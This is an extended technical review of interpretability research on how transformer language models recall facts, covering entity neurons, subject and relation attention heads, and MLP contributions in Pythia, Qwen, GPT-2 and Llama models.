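The Google DeepMind team first tested a hypothesis called single-step detokenization. It holds that many neurons in layers 2 to 6 perform such tests directly on the name tokens, and that each then writes every fact the model knows about the person. Several neurons would represent each athlete, and each of those neurons would also represent other athletes. This is a form of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It produces errors, because a neuron that fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan will also fire for Tim Jordan. The errors can cancel when the model adds up the outputs of many neurons.

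Suppose, with invented numbers, that Michael Jordan's name activates 20 neurons, and that each neuron also serves two other athletes chosen at random from three sports. Each neuron adds one point to the sport of each of its three athletes. Basketball gets 20 points from Jordan, and the other athletes add about 13 points to each sport. Basketball therefore leads by 20 on average, give or take about 5, and removing one neuron cuts the average lead to 19. If there were only one neuron, a wrong sport would win outright two times in nine, whenever both of the other athletes played the same wrong sport. When neurons share facts in this way, the answer comes only from their total, so losing one neuron reduces the lead slightly and the answer survives without any later layer compensating.

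Three experiments counted against the single-step version of this idea. If each neuron reads the raw name and writes the finished facts, the five layers should work in parallel. The team cut the paths between pairs of MLP layers, replacing what one layer passed to another with its average. Performance dropped considerably, especially for paths that started at layer 2, so later layers do use what earlier ones produce. (A layer that merely rescaled the surname for later layers would cause some of this damage too.)

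The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his college state, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They averaged out each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each answer. The neurons' effects on one fact were mostly unrelated to their effects on another. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers are years, his draft in 1984 and his Olympic appearance in 1992. The test covered only one athlete, and self-repair might distort the effects of removing single neurons, but neurons that write all of Jordan's facts at once should still have produced high correlations.

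The third experiment measured where the model combines the two names. For any number E inside the model, the team defined its non-linear excess as

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(both different)

This is 0 if the effects of the two names simply add, 1 for a perfect test that both names are present, and −1 for a test that either is. For the neurons that feed head 20 directly, the team calculated how much of the excess arose in each neuron's own function f. The median share was about 23%, so most of the combining had happened in earlier neurons.

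### Scrambling the name first

The next hypothesis, hash and lookup, was that the early layers first turn each full name into a new vector, called a hash, that is nearly unrelated to the vectors of other names, even names that share a token. Neurons in later layers would then respond to the hashes of baseball players, basketball players and so on.

This would solve a real problem. Suppose a neuron with input weights w responds to any name whose score is above some threshold. As long as each name is a plain sum of its tokens,

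w · (Michael + Jordan) + w · (Tim + Duncan) = w · (Michael + Duncan) + w · (Tim + Jordan)

If both real players score above the threshold, at least one of the invented names must do so as well. Hashing breaks this equality.

The MLP layers process names in a largely nonlinear way. The team compared the average MLP output for two real names with the average after swapping their surnames. They scored the difference on a scale from 0, for a linear layer, to 1, for a layer that treats the swapped names like any unknown names. Most MLP layers scored 0.6 to 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training made the layers better at separating names.

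Two other results contradict a pure hashing stage. A classifier trained to predict the sport from the vectors improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, although a hash should carry no information about the sport. Its accuracy started at about 50% on the summed tokens, against 33% for guessing, and the largest late rise came between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown names as early as layer 1, although hashing should treat both alike. The team concluded that the strong hypothesis is false, and that a partial one, in which the early layers both scramble names and begin to look them up, is very hard to disprove.

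Neuron 6045 in layer 5 has a recognisable role, which is to fire more for baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random other athlete, it responds more strongly to the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron therefore contributes substantially, but the model usually still gets the answer right without it. The neuron partly amplifies baseball information from earlier layers, and it also fires on unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

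The team judged that they had "mostly failed" to explain the five layers neuron by neuron, and stopped after six or seven months of full-time work. The task was hard partly because 1,500 facts are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in these layers, so many explanations can fit. Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a large embedding table for whole names and studying how later layers use its entries. In a later review, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" but counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most.

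### Why a lookup table has no simpler steps inside

The failure may come from the task itself, not just from the choice of hypotheses. In its fourth post, the Google DeepMind team distinguishes tasks with a general rule from tasks of pure memorisation. Matching players to teams is memorisation, because knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

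An intermediate step is informative when it represents a general property that helps with the answer. For example, a neuron that detects vertical edges helps classify many images, including new ones. If the five layers computed a similarly useful property of names for predicting sports, the model could use it to guess the sport of an athlete who wasn't in its training data, and the task would not be pure memorisation. If the task is pure memorisation, we should expect to find only irrelevant properties, such as "the first name is George", and rough early versions of the answer. The gradual rise in the classifier's accuracy is consistent with pure memorisation.

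One exact description is always available. For a fixed list of athletes, a neuron's behaviour can be written as a table with one entry per athlete:

neuron = 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

Adding such tables gives another table, so the network is a sum of tables that happens to give the highest total to the right sport for each athlete. Any network with a finite list of inputs can be described as a sum of tables. Networks that have learned general rules also have a shorter description, but the team argues that a network that has only memorised does not.

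Athletes' sports are not a pure case of lookup, since the separate name tokens already give 50% accuracy. A name's cultural origin may also help predict the sport. The argument is also limited because it rules out helpful general categories but not a network with one neuron for each person. Each neuron's table would then have a single large entry and be easy to read. Nanda and colleagues thought this arrangement too inefficient for a model to use.

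### Single neurons for Obama and Paris

Neuroscientists call this arrangement a "grandmother cell." According to Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025), the term goes back to a mocking 1969 lecture by Jerome Lettvin about a fictional surgeon who erases all of a patient's memories of his mother by deleting one brain cell. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for the equivalent in seven language models and found the clearest evidence in Qwen2.5-7B base, the version without instruction tuning.

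They took 200 popular people, places, works and organisations and wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded every MLP neuron's activation and expressed it as z, the number of standard deviations from that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

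A neuron that averages 10 with a spread of 1 scores 100, while one that averages 10 with a spread of 5 scores 20. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model became the candidate for each entity. For 99% of entities, it was in layers 0 to 5 of 28, although the ranking did not favour early layers. The ranking is noisy for individual entities because Yona and colleagues used only two prompts for each. Two activations can be close by chance, which makes the spread small and the score large.

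To test whether the model uses these neurons, they multiplied each candidate's activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. Multiplying the activation of Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump only fell to 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 caused a substantial loss for their own entity without destabilising the model. The rate was higher for places (56 of 82) than for people (26 of 48).

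Multiplying a neuron's output by −3 changes it four times as much as setting it to zero, because it removes the vector the neuron normally writes and then subtracts that vector three more times. The Obama result shows that this neuron's output strongly affects recall about Obama. It is weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron, since the reversed vector may also cancel information about Obama from other neurons.

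Yona and colleagues also tried to produce the facts without the entity's name. They replaced it with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over entities, and then activated a single neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model ranked the answer's first token in its top five when given the real name. With the entity's own neuron active, that token was in the top five for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron or with the average vector alone. Activating one neuron succeeded for 41 of 79 entities, and activating the top five neurons together succeeded for 42.

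These figures are somewhat optimistic because the experimenters chose the best activation strength for each entity, from values up to 200 times the usual deviation from the average. Counting the first token also credits the model for a word the neuron makes likely regardless of the question. Still, the large gap from the wrong-neuron control shows that the effect is specific to the entity.

The top-ranked neuron usually stayed the same when "Barack Obama" was misspelled or rephrased. The same was true for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts. *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, used clustering to examine how five models represent different mentions of the same entity, and found that the models identify entities effectively. So Qwen is not the only model that recognises an entity under several names, and vectors can cluster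 by entity without a dedicated neuron.

Instruction tuning hardly changed the neurons: in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same one. Other model families gave weaker results.

| Model | Neurons passing the ablation test, of 200 | Of those, entities passing the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 131 | 75 (57%) |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 (62%) |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 (36%) |
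| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 (13%) |

OLMo's high rate in the last column applies to far fewer neurons, and the ablation in its example also damaged recall about the control entity. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model in the same family as Qwen2.5, the best neurons were again in early layers, but the causal effects were weaker.

### One fact, every fact, or the name itself

If Pythia had a neuron for Michael Jordan like Qwen's neuron for Obama, removing it should have affected all nine facts that Google DeepMind tested. Their low correlations are evidence against such a neuron, at least in layers 2 to 6. But the two studies used different interventions, and averaging out a neuron might miss an effect that shows clearly at −3. Their targets also differed. Most of the 1,500 athletes are far less famous than Obama, and Yona and colleagues report that reliable neurons are more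 common for popular entities.

Facts about a person may be stored across many components even when a single neuron gives access to them. A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled up or down. For Obama, this vector could contain his spouse, birthplace and party, or it could be a code for his identity that later layers use to look those facts up. Yona and colleagues favour the second reading, in which many other components hold the facts. Geva, who co-authored both this study and the earlier work on enrichment, had described attributes loading gradually, which is compatible with a single access neuron early in the process. To separate the two readings, an experimenter could activate the neuron at X while blocking the later MLP layers at that position. The answers should remain correct only if the neuron's own vector already contains the facts.

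The best explanation for what happens when Obama's neuron is reversed is also that the model stops recognizing the name. The score of 0.123 is close to the unfamiliar end of the scale, which compares his name with names the model has never seen. The loss affected more than one relation, but two questions per entity are too few to show that every fact is lost.

"Recognition of the entity" may be too precise a description. In Yona and colleagues' published list of neurons, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron. So do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures neurons at that word. These neurons may therefore respond partly to the word. If so, reversing the Madrid neuron would disturb recall about the club as well as the city. The entries for the city and the club both passed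 the ablation test, so its controls evidently do not rule out damage to related names.

The difference between facts and access to them matters when making a model forget an entity. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) defines removing an entity as removing all the facts about it. Reversing an access neuron leaves the weights that hold those facts unchanged. Every question in Yona and colleagues' test named the entity, so the test covered only access through the name. A prompt such as "Joe Biden was vice president to" starts from a different subject, and the model might still complete it with "Barack Obama".

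## Four kinds of contribution in Pythia-2.8b and how they add up

After the early layers have added facts about Michael Jordan to the last token of his name, the model still has to predict "basketball" at the end of the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues studied this later stage in Pythia-2.8b, the same model in which the Google DeepMind team traced athletes' names. They found four kinds of component that raise the right answer's score at the final position: heads that read the subject, heads that read the relation, heads that read both, and MLP layers.

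By their definition, an additive mechanism needs several components that each raise the right answer, differ in what else they raise, and reinforce the right answer when summed. A model's answers alone can't show that it uses such a mechanism. In the divisibility example, a model that memorised the multiples of six would give the same answers as one that adds up the two simpler rules. Telling them apart requires measuring what each component contributes.

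### A small set of prompts

Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations with 6 to 15 subjects each. Every prompt starts with "Fact:", which slightly improved the model's answers. They kept a prompt only if the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first.

Several requirements kept the set small. The prompt had to determine the first token of the answer, which ruled out "The Eiffel Tower is in", since both Paris and France fit. The selection was also meant to avoid synonyms such as "football" and "soccer", and answers that the model could copy from the subject's name. Most of the answers belong to common categories such as sports, countries and cities. Some prompts test association more than knowledge. For example, the subjects for "is a professor at the university of" include Charles Darwin, who never held a university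 post.

GPT-4 drafted the wider sets of subject attributes and relation attributes for each prompt, and Chughtai and colleagues edited them by hand.

### Splitting a head's output by source token

Direct logit attribution can split a head's term in the logit of a token v by the position that each part came from:

contribution(v) = Σ_j A_j (u_v · W x_j) / S

Here A_j is the attention weight on position j, x_j is the vector at that position, W is the head's fixed matrix, u_v is the direction of v, and S is the normalisation factor. Summing over the positions of "Michael Jordan" gives the subject part of the head's contribution, and summing over those of "plays the sport of" gives the relation part. A small remainder comes from "Fact:".

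Chughtai and colleagues averaged each head's two parts for the right answer over all prompts with the same relation. They call a head a subject head if its subject part is more than ten times its relation part, and a relation head if its relation part is more than ten times its subject part. All other heads are mixed heads. A head's type can therefore differ between relations, such as sports and countries. In most cases, subject heads attend mainly to the subject and relation heads mainly to the relation, although the definition does not use attention weights directly.

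The split shows where a head read its information, which may differ from where that information originated. If an earlier layer has copied facts about Jordan to the word "sport", a head that reads them there has a larger relation part.

### Subject heads and the question in the prompt

Because W is fixed, Chughtai and colleagues could test what a subject head would promote for any subject. They gave the last token of the subject all of the head's attention and calculated the resulting logits. The table shows some of the top tokens for three heads. L21H9 means head 9 in layer 21, counting both from 0.

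| Subject head | Michael Jordan | The Colosseum | The Taj Mahal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L21H9 (sports) | basketball, shooting | fight | nothing above the 1% cut-off |
| L17H2 (countries) | USA, Chicago | Italy, Rome | India |
| L17H17 (countries) | Jordan, Nile | Italy, Rome | Indian, Pakistani |

Each head covers a loosely defined topic. For example, L21H9 promotes "fight" for the Colosseum, and L17H17 apparently responds to the surname in "Michael Jordan" as if it were the name of the country.

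Subject heads also promote facts about the subject that don't answer the prompt. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head adds considerably to the logit of "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Other components raise the logits of countries, so the model can still answer correctly, but related words remain high in its ranking. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", the model ranks "football" first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth.

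In Chughtai and colleagues' account of Pythia-2.8b, the relation mainly influences the answer by adding its own contribution to the logits. Geva and colleagues had proposed that the relation guides attention to the matching attribute, but Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that clearly work this way, all concerned with countries. L17H2, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city.

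Evidence from newer models suggests that the relation plays a larger role in guiding attention. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters on facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In every layer, changing the relation altered which heads attended to the subject's last token far more than changing the year did.

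Niwa and colleagues then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to that token was most sensitive to the relation, and removed only what these heads read from it. The model's top prediction changed in 52% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Removing the same kind of input from random heads with contributions of similar size changed the prediction in 8% to 12% of prompts. Later components could still compensate, so any self-repair was often not enough to preserve the original prediction.

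In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) also split the outputs of attention heads by source token. They trained simple classifiers to tell which of five relations a sentence expressed, using these outputs just before the model wrote the second entity. In four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time with the full outputs. With only the part that the heads read from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%, against 20% for guessing. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore came from other tokens. The classifiers may still have done better than guessing because the relation changes what heads read from the subject, or just because different relations tend to have different kinds of subject, such as rivers and actors.

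### Relation heads and late MLP layers

Relation heads promote many answers of the requested kind and barely distinguish between subjects. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the most important relation head in Pythia-2.8b ranks "territory" first and "France" eleventh. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the top relation head ranks "games" first and "basketball" thirty-first, below "soccer" and "tennis".

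Chughtai and colleagues tested whether these heads carry hidden information about the subject by copying the outputs of the five most important relation heads from one athlete's prompt into another's. On average, the model did no worse. The same swap between landmarks slightly reduced the correct country's lead over the other landmark's country, so the heads' outputs are not completely independent of the subject.

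The MLP layers at the final position have a similar direct effect. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, their summed output most strongly promotes "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and France is not among the top countries. For "England has the capital city of", it promotes Budapest and Oslo. These preferences vary little from subject to subject. But for some relations, the MLP layers also have an indirect effect that depends on the subject. Chughtai and colleagues do not explain this effect.

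*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a very small network, without MLP layers, that can recall facts with the same division of work. A relation head outputs the sum of all attributes of the requested type, and a subject head supplies the other contribution.

### A mixed head adds up "basketball"

Head L22H15 is a mixed head for sports. On the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it makes these contributions to two competing tokens:

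| Source | basketball | games |
|---|---|---|
| Subject tokens | 0.397 | about 0.27 |
| Relation tokens | 1.026 | 1.082 |
| Whole head | 1.427 | 1.354 |

(The 0.27 is the difference between the other two figures for "games"; the whole-head figures also include any small contribution from "Fact:".)

"Games" leads by 0.056 on the relation part alone, but "basketball" leads by about 0.13 on the subject part, which is enough to put it first overall. Contributions therefore add up within a single head as well as across components.

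The final margin is a logit difference of only 0.073, which makes "basketball" about 8% more likely relative to "games", since e^0.073 is 1.08. The head adds 1.427 to the logit of "basketball", which makes it about four times as likely relative to a token whose logit the head leaves unchanged. The head mostly raises "basketball" along with other words about sports, and the choice of the exact sport depends on other components.

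For other athletes, the subject part matters more. With Tom Brady as the subject, L22H15 adds 0.893 to "football" from his name and 0.561 from the relation. The head also has uses outside this task. When Chughtai and colleagues ran it on 10,000 CounterFact prompts, its strongest outputs included television, broadcasting and payment as well as sports.

### How stable the head types are

The three types simplify a continuous range, and Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of the mixed heads is fuzzy. They list L26H8 as a mixed head for countries, but its classification depends heavily on the choice of prompts. For the Colosseum, it adds 0.963 to "Italy" from the subject and 0.109 from the relation, a ratio of about 9, which makes it mixed. For the Eiffel Tower, it adds 1.815 and 0.086 to "France", a ratio of about 21, which would make it a subject head. For the Taj Mahal, it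 favours "Paris" and ranks "India" below more than 22,000 other tokens.

Mixed heads can also do quite different things. L17H30, another mixed head for sports, mostly promotes "players", "player" and "play". For Jordan, it raises "basketball" by 0.782 and "players" by 1.716, so this head alone would give a poor answer to the question. It still raises "basketball" relative to unrelated words.

Training can change which heads do which job. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced the components behind factual predictions in 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and in the finished model. They sorted heads by how widely they contributed, from those active on more than about a tenth of all tokens to those that passed the same threshold only on the answers to particular facts. The number of heads with any such role rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. The heads specific to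 single answers changed most. Of the heads that had this role in either the last snapshot or the finished model, only 20% had it in both. The last snapshot comes less than a third of the way through training, so this comparison spans most of the training run. Some of the turnover may also come from heads close to the threshold for having a role.

Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) sorted heads into similar types in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, as they trained GPT-2 models further on facts about invented people. Subject heads were almost absent from the circuits at first and became more common, while relation heads became rarer and the share of mixed heads stayed about the same. This is consistent with the models learning the general form of the answers before they can connect each name with its facts.

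### How much each kind contributes

For each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues selected the ten heads with the largest direct contributions. Across all prompts, 37% of these were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's final logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

These shares leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit, and such components can have large effects. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that the last layer of GPT-2 small makes the correct capital less likely in prompts about countries. Cancelling this effect raised the capital's probability from 5.5% to 25.9%.

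The shares also depend on the baseline, which here is the average token in the vocabulary. A component that raises every country's logit by 3 is credited with the full 3 for "Italy", although it doesn't help the model choose Italy over Spain. Most of the 30% from the MLP layers is of this kind.

To test whether each part is necessary, Chughtai and colleagues cut the direct path from one kind of component to the logits. The table shows the increase in loss after each cut for eight of the ten relations. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer, averaged over the prompts for a relation.

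| Relation | Loss before any cut | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| is from the country of | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |
| plays in the league called the | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
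| is a professor at the university of | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| is a product by the company of | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Raising e to the power of minus the loss converts it into a typical probability. For "is in the country of", the intact model typically gives the right country a probability of 60%. This falls to 17% without the subject heads, 1.6% without the relation heads, 9% without the mixed heads and 21% without the MLP layers.

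For "plays the sport of", the typical probability falls from 51% to 45% without the subject heads, and to 5% without the mixed heads. Seven of the ten most important heads for this relation are mixed and two are subject heads, so most of the information about the athlete probably arrives through mixed heads. For countries, four of the top ten are subject heads and four are mixed.

Percentage increases can mislead when the starting losses differ. Cutting the subject heads raises the loss by 250% for "is in the country of" and by 191% for macronutrients, but the first increase adds 1.28 to the loss and the second adds 3.05. For macronutrients, the typical probability falls from 20% to 1% without the subject heads, and only to 17% without the relation heads.

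In six of the eight relations, the most damaging cut is to the relation heads or the MLP layers, not to either kind of head that reads the subject. The measure may partly explain this, because the loss compares the right answer with the whole vocabulary and so rises sharply if words of the wrong kind become more likely.

These cuts prevent self-repair, which is why Chughtai and colleagues preferred them to ordinary ablation. Their results show that the direct contribution of each kind of component matters when the rest of the model is unchanged. They don't measure the effect of an ordinary ablation, which could be smaller because of self-repair or larger because the removed components also provide input to later ones. The losses also don't show whether the right answer still ranked first, since a country with a probability of 17% may rank above every other token.

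### Subject information on the relation tokens

The relation heads in Pythia-2.8b promote mostly the same sports for every athlete. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, however, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head, L26H6, that promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attends only to the relation tokens.

They suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the athlete from the name to the word "sport", where L26H6 could read them. To test this, they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject tokens. L26H6 then promoted a consistent set of sports regardless of the athlete, and it remained the most important relation head on many of these prompts. This is good evidence that the athlete's name influences L26H6 through the relation tokens, an effect they call subject-to-relation propagation.

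The evidence for the same effect in Pythia-2.8b is weaker. For 18 combinations of a mixed head and a prompt, the experiment blocked attention to the subject from all relation tokens except the last and measured how highly each head's relation part ranked the right answer. On average, the right answer fell by 167 places. Nearly all of this came from one case, L26H8 on the Taj Mahal, where "India" fell by 2,860 places from a rank already worse than 22,000th. The median fall was 2 places, and in seven cases the rank stayed the same or improved. The effect was still large in some heads. For the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to 16th place in the relation part of L23H22 and from first to 78th in that of L21H23.

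Chughtai and colleagues called the four mechanisms "distinct and independent" in the abstract of an earlier version of their paper. That description fits the smaller model better than the larger one, where the relation part can contain the answer for a particular subject. Propagation is also one way around the attention blocking that Geva and colleagues used, because a final position that cannot attend to "Michael Jordan" can still read facts about him from "sport".

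### Do heads or MLP layers produce the answer?

Lv and colleagues give a different account, in which attention heads carry the subject's name to the final position and a later MLP layer turns the name into the answer, much as the function call get_capital(France) would return Paris. They tested this mainly on GPT-2 small, with 15 countries in 15 phrasings, and repeated parts of the analysis on larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B.

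At the final position of GPT-2 small, the country's name becomes prominent after layer 9. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, attend mainly to the country and write its name into that position. The country is still ahead after the attention heads of layer 10 add their outputs, and the capital overtakes it only after that layer's MLP adds its own.

The output of this MLP layer does not itself promote the capital. Read on its own, it gives both the country and the capital a probability of about zero. To find out how it could still change the answer, Lv and colleagues approximated it as

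m = b + Σ_h w_h a_h + w_r r

where m is the MLP output, a_h is the output of head h in the same layer, r is the vector that enters the layer, the w terms are fitted weights, and b is a fitted constant vector. They then looked only at the plane that contains the directions of the country and the capital. In this plane, b points almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 would mean the same direction. The full MLP output reaches 0.361.

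The figure of 0.946 is less striking than it looks, because a random direction in a plane comes at least this close to a given direction about one time in ten. The corresponding figures were 0.821 for GPT-2 large and 0.661 for GPT-2 medium.

The fitted vector b is also the same for every country. It can raise the scores of capitals in general and lower the scores of countries in general, but it cannot raise Paris specifically for France and Tokyo specifically for Japan. In this way, b resembles the relation-driven contributions in Pythia-2.8b. The information that selects Paris must come from another part of the sum.

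One source is L9H8, a head that Lv and colleagues identified themselves. When they applied its matrix to the vector of a country, the correct capital was among the highest-scoring tokens, and this worked for some capitals even with the bare embedding. They regard this as a partial application of the function. So even in GPT-2 small, at least one head contributes directly to the answer as well as passing on the subject.

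Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, give stronger evidence for the role of MLP layers. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. In the middle layers, attention outputs mainly promoted the subject's own name. From the middle layers onwards, MLP outputs promoted all three answers much more strongly than attention did. They also blocked attention to the subject, measured how the MLP outputs changed, and found that the MLP layers use the subject information that attention brings. In Pythia-2.8b, by contrast, the direct output of the MLP layers hardly depends on the subject.

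Cutting heads' direct paths to the logits helps decide between the accounts, at least for Pythia-2.8b. For "is in the country of", cutting the subject heads' direct path lowered the answer's typical probability from 60% to 17%. The cut would have done little harm if these heads only delivered the subject's name to later MLP layers, because those layers would still have received the name. The heads must therefore write something that makes the answer more likely without further processing.

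The kind of fact may also matter. Yan and Jia saw attention promote the answers more clearly for cities than for songs and films. Chughtai and colleagues mostly used prompts whose answers are countries, cities and sports, which are small sets of common words. A head could learn to map many subjects directly to such answers, while song titles may need more processing in MLP layers. If so, the two accounts describe the same two routes in different proportions.

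### Do the contributions still add up when later layers can react?

In any model, a logit is the sum of its terms, even if removing one route would change what another does. To find out whether routes contribute separately, an experimenter has to remove each one and measure the total effect.

Niwa and colleagues ran such a test on the year in their prompts. In "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the final position can get information about the year directly, by attending to "2010", or through the subject tokens, which also attend to it. They blocked every later position from attending to the year, then reopened the route through the subject, the direct route, or both. They measured how much each setting increased the right answer's logit relative to the logit of the answer for another year, using the fully blocked setting as the baseline.

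The gains from each route alone summed to within 5% of the gain from both together in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B the sum was 7% lower than the joint gain, a small but statistically significant difference. The sum would have been twice the joint gain if either route were enough alone, and close to zero if the model needed both at once. Because later layers could change in response, these results are better evidence for addition than direct attribution can provide. Together, the two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's effect in the unmodified models, and the rest depended on other tokens attending to the year.

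The test concerns two routes for the year, so it does not directly confirm that subject and relation contributions add up. It also compares two answers to the same question, which cancels out anything that raises both, such as a general preference for football clubs.

The direct route combines features of both accounts of recall. Niwa and colleagues took what the final position reads from the year in one run and inserted it into a run with a different year. This recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two runs when the MLP layers at the final position could respond, and at most 1% when their outputs stayed fixed. Attention supplies the year and MLP layers turn it into a preference for an answer, as Lv and colleagues describe. Still, the combined effect of this route and the one through the subject is almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

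In 73% to 82% of the cases where at least one route helped on its own, both did. Each route's share of the summed gains varied with the relation. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% for political and other positions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 46% for membership of a sports team. Blocking that route would therefore damage the model's knowledge of who held an office more than its knowledge of who played for which club.

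## Relation-driven contributions: neurons and heads that respond to the kind of answer wanted

In Pythia-2.8b, relation heads and MLP layers together supply about half of the right answer's logit, and their output is nearly the same for every athlete or landmark. This raises the questions of what produces the contribution inside a model and whether it counts as recall, since a push towards "football" that ignores the athlete could be little more than a guess.

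In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) traced the relation's contribution by adding noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject tokens, then restoring single MLP or attention outputs. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output at the last relation token, which was also the final position, recovered an average of 2.23 percentage points of the answer's probability across layers. No other position exceeded 0.06 points. They also measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the final position were among 200 possible answers to the relation. This share rose from the first layer to layer 36 of 48, and blocking MLP layers reduced it much more than blocking attention did. Answers of the right kind therefore build up gradually at the final position, mostly through MLP layers. Some of this build-up may depend on the subject, because attention also brings subject information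 to that position.

### Choosing neurons by relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that respond to particular relations in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, a landmark's country and a star's constellation, with more than 300 facts for each. They set aside 50 facts per relation for testing, turned the rest into questions such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and kept the questions that the model answered correctly.

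They then treated each neuron as a classifier. For every prompt, they averaged the neuron's output over all tokens and measured how well this average separated prompts about one relation from four times as many prompts about other relations. Their score, average precision, is 1 if all prompts about the relation rank above the others. It is about 0.2 for an uninformative neuron, because a fifth of the prompts are about the relation. They took the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as candidates for that relation, and most were in the middle layers.

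Liu and colleagues define neurons more broadly than usual. They count every output of the three weight matrices in an MLP layer, including each coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The smaller model has 835,584 neurons by this count, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of them.

Switching off a relation's 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy on the test facts for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The test facts had new subjects, so the neurons must matter for more than particular people or companies. Neurons chosen with English prompts usually also affected the same relation in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, so they don't just respond to English wording. One exception was the larger model's set for the countries where landmarks are located. Switching off that set eliminated correct answers in English but not in German.

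### Losses that accumulate

Liu and colleagues repeated the test in the smaller model with between 10 and 50,000 neurons switched off. Accuracy on constellations fell from 80% to 50% with 50 neurons off, and accuracy on musicians' instruments was similarly sensitive. Most relations lost a lot of accuracy only at 3,000 or 10,000 neurons. Accuracy on occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 off, which is 6% of the model's neurons. Switching off up to about 3,000 neurons for one relation left average accuracy on the others stable.

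The smaller model answered 103 test questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off but incorrectly with the top 3,000 off. When Liu and colleagues switched off only the 2,000 additional neurons, the model failed on 25 of these questions. It answered the other 78 correctly with either group off, but not with both off.

Additive contributions, self-repair, and groups of neurons that can substitute for one another would each produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues scored only whether the answer was right, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

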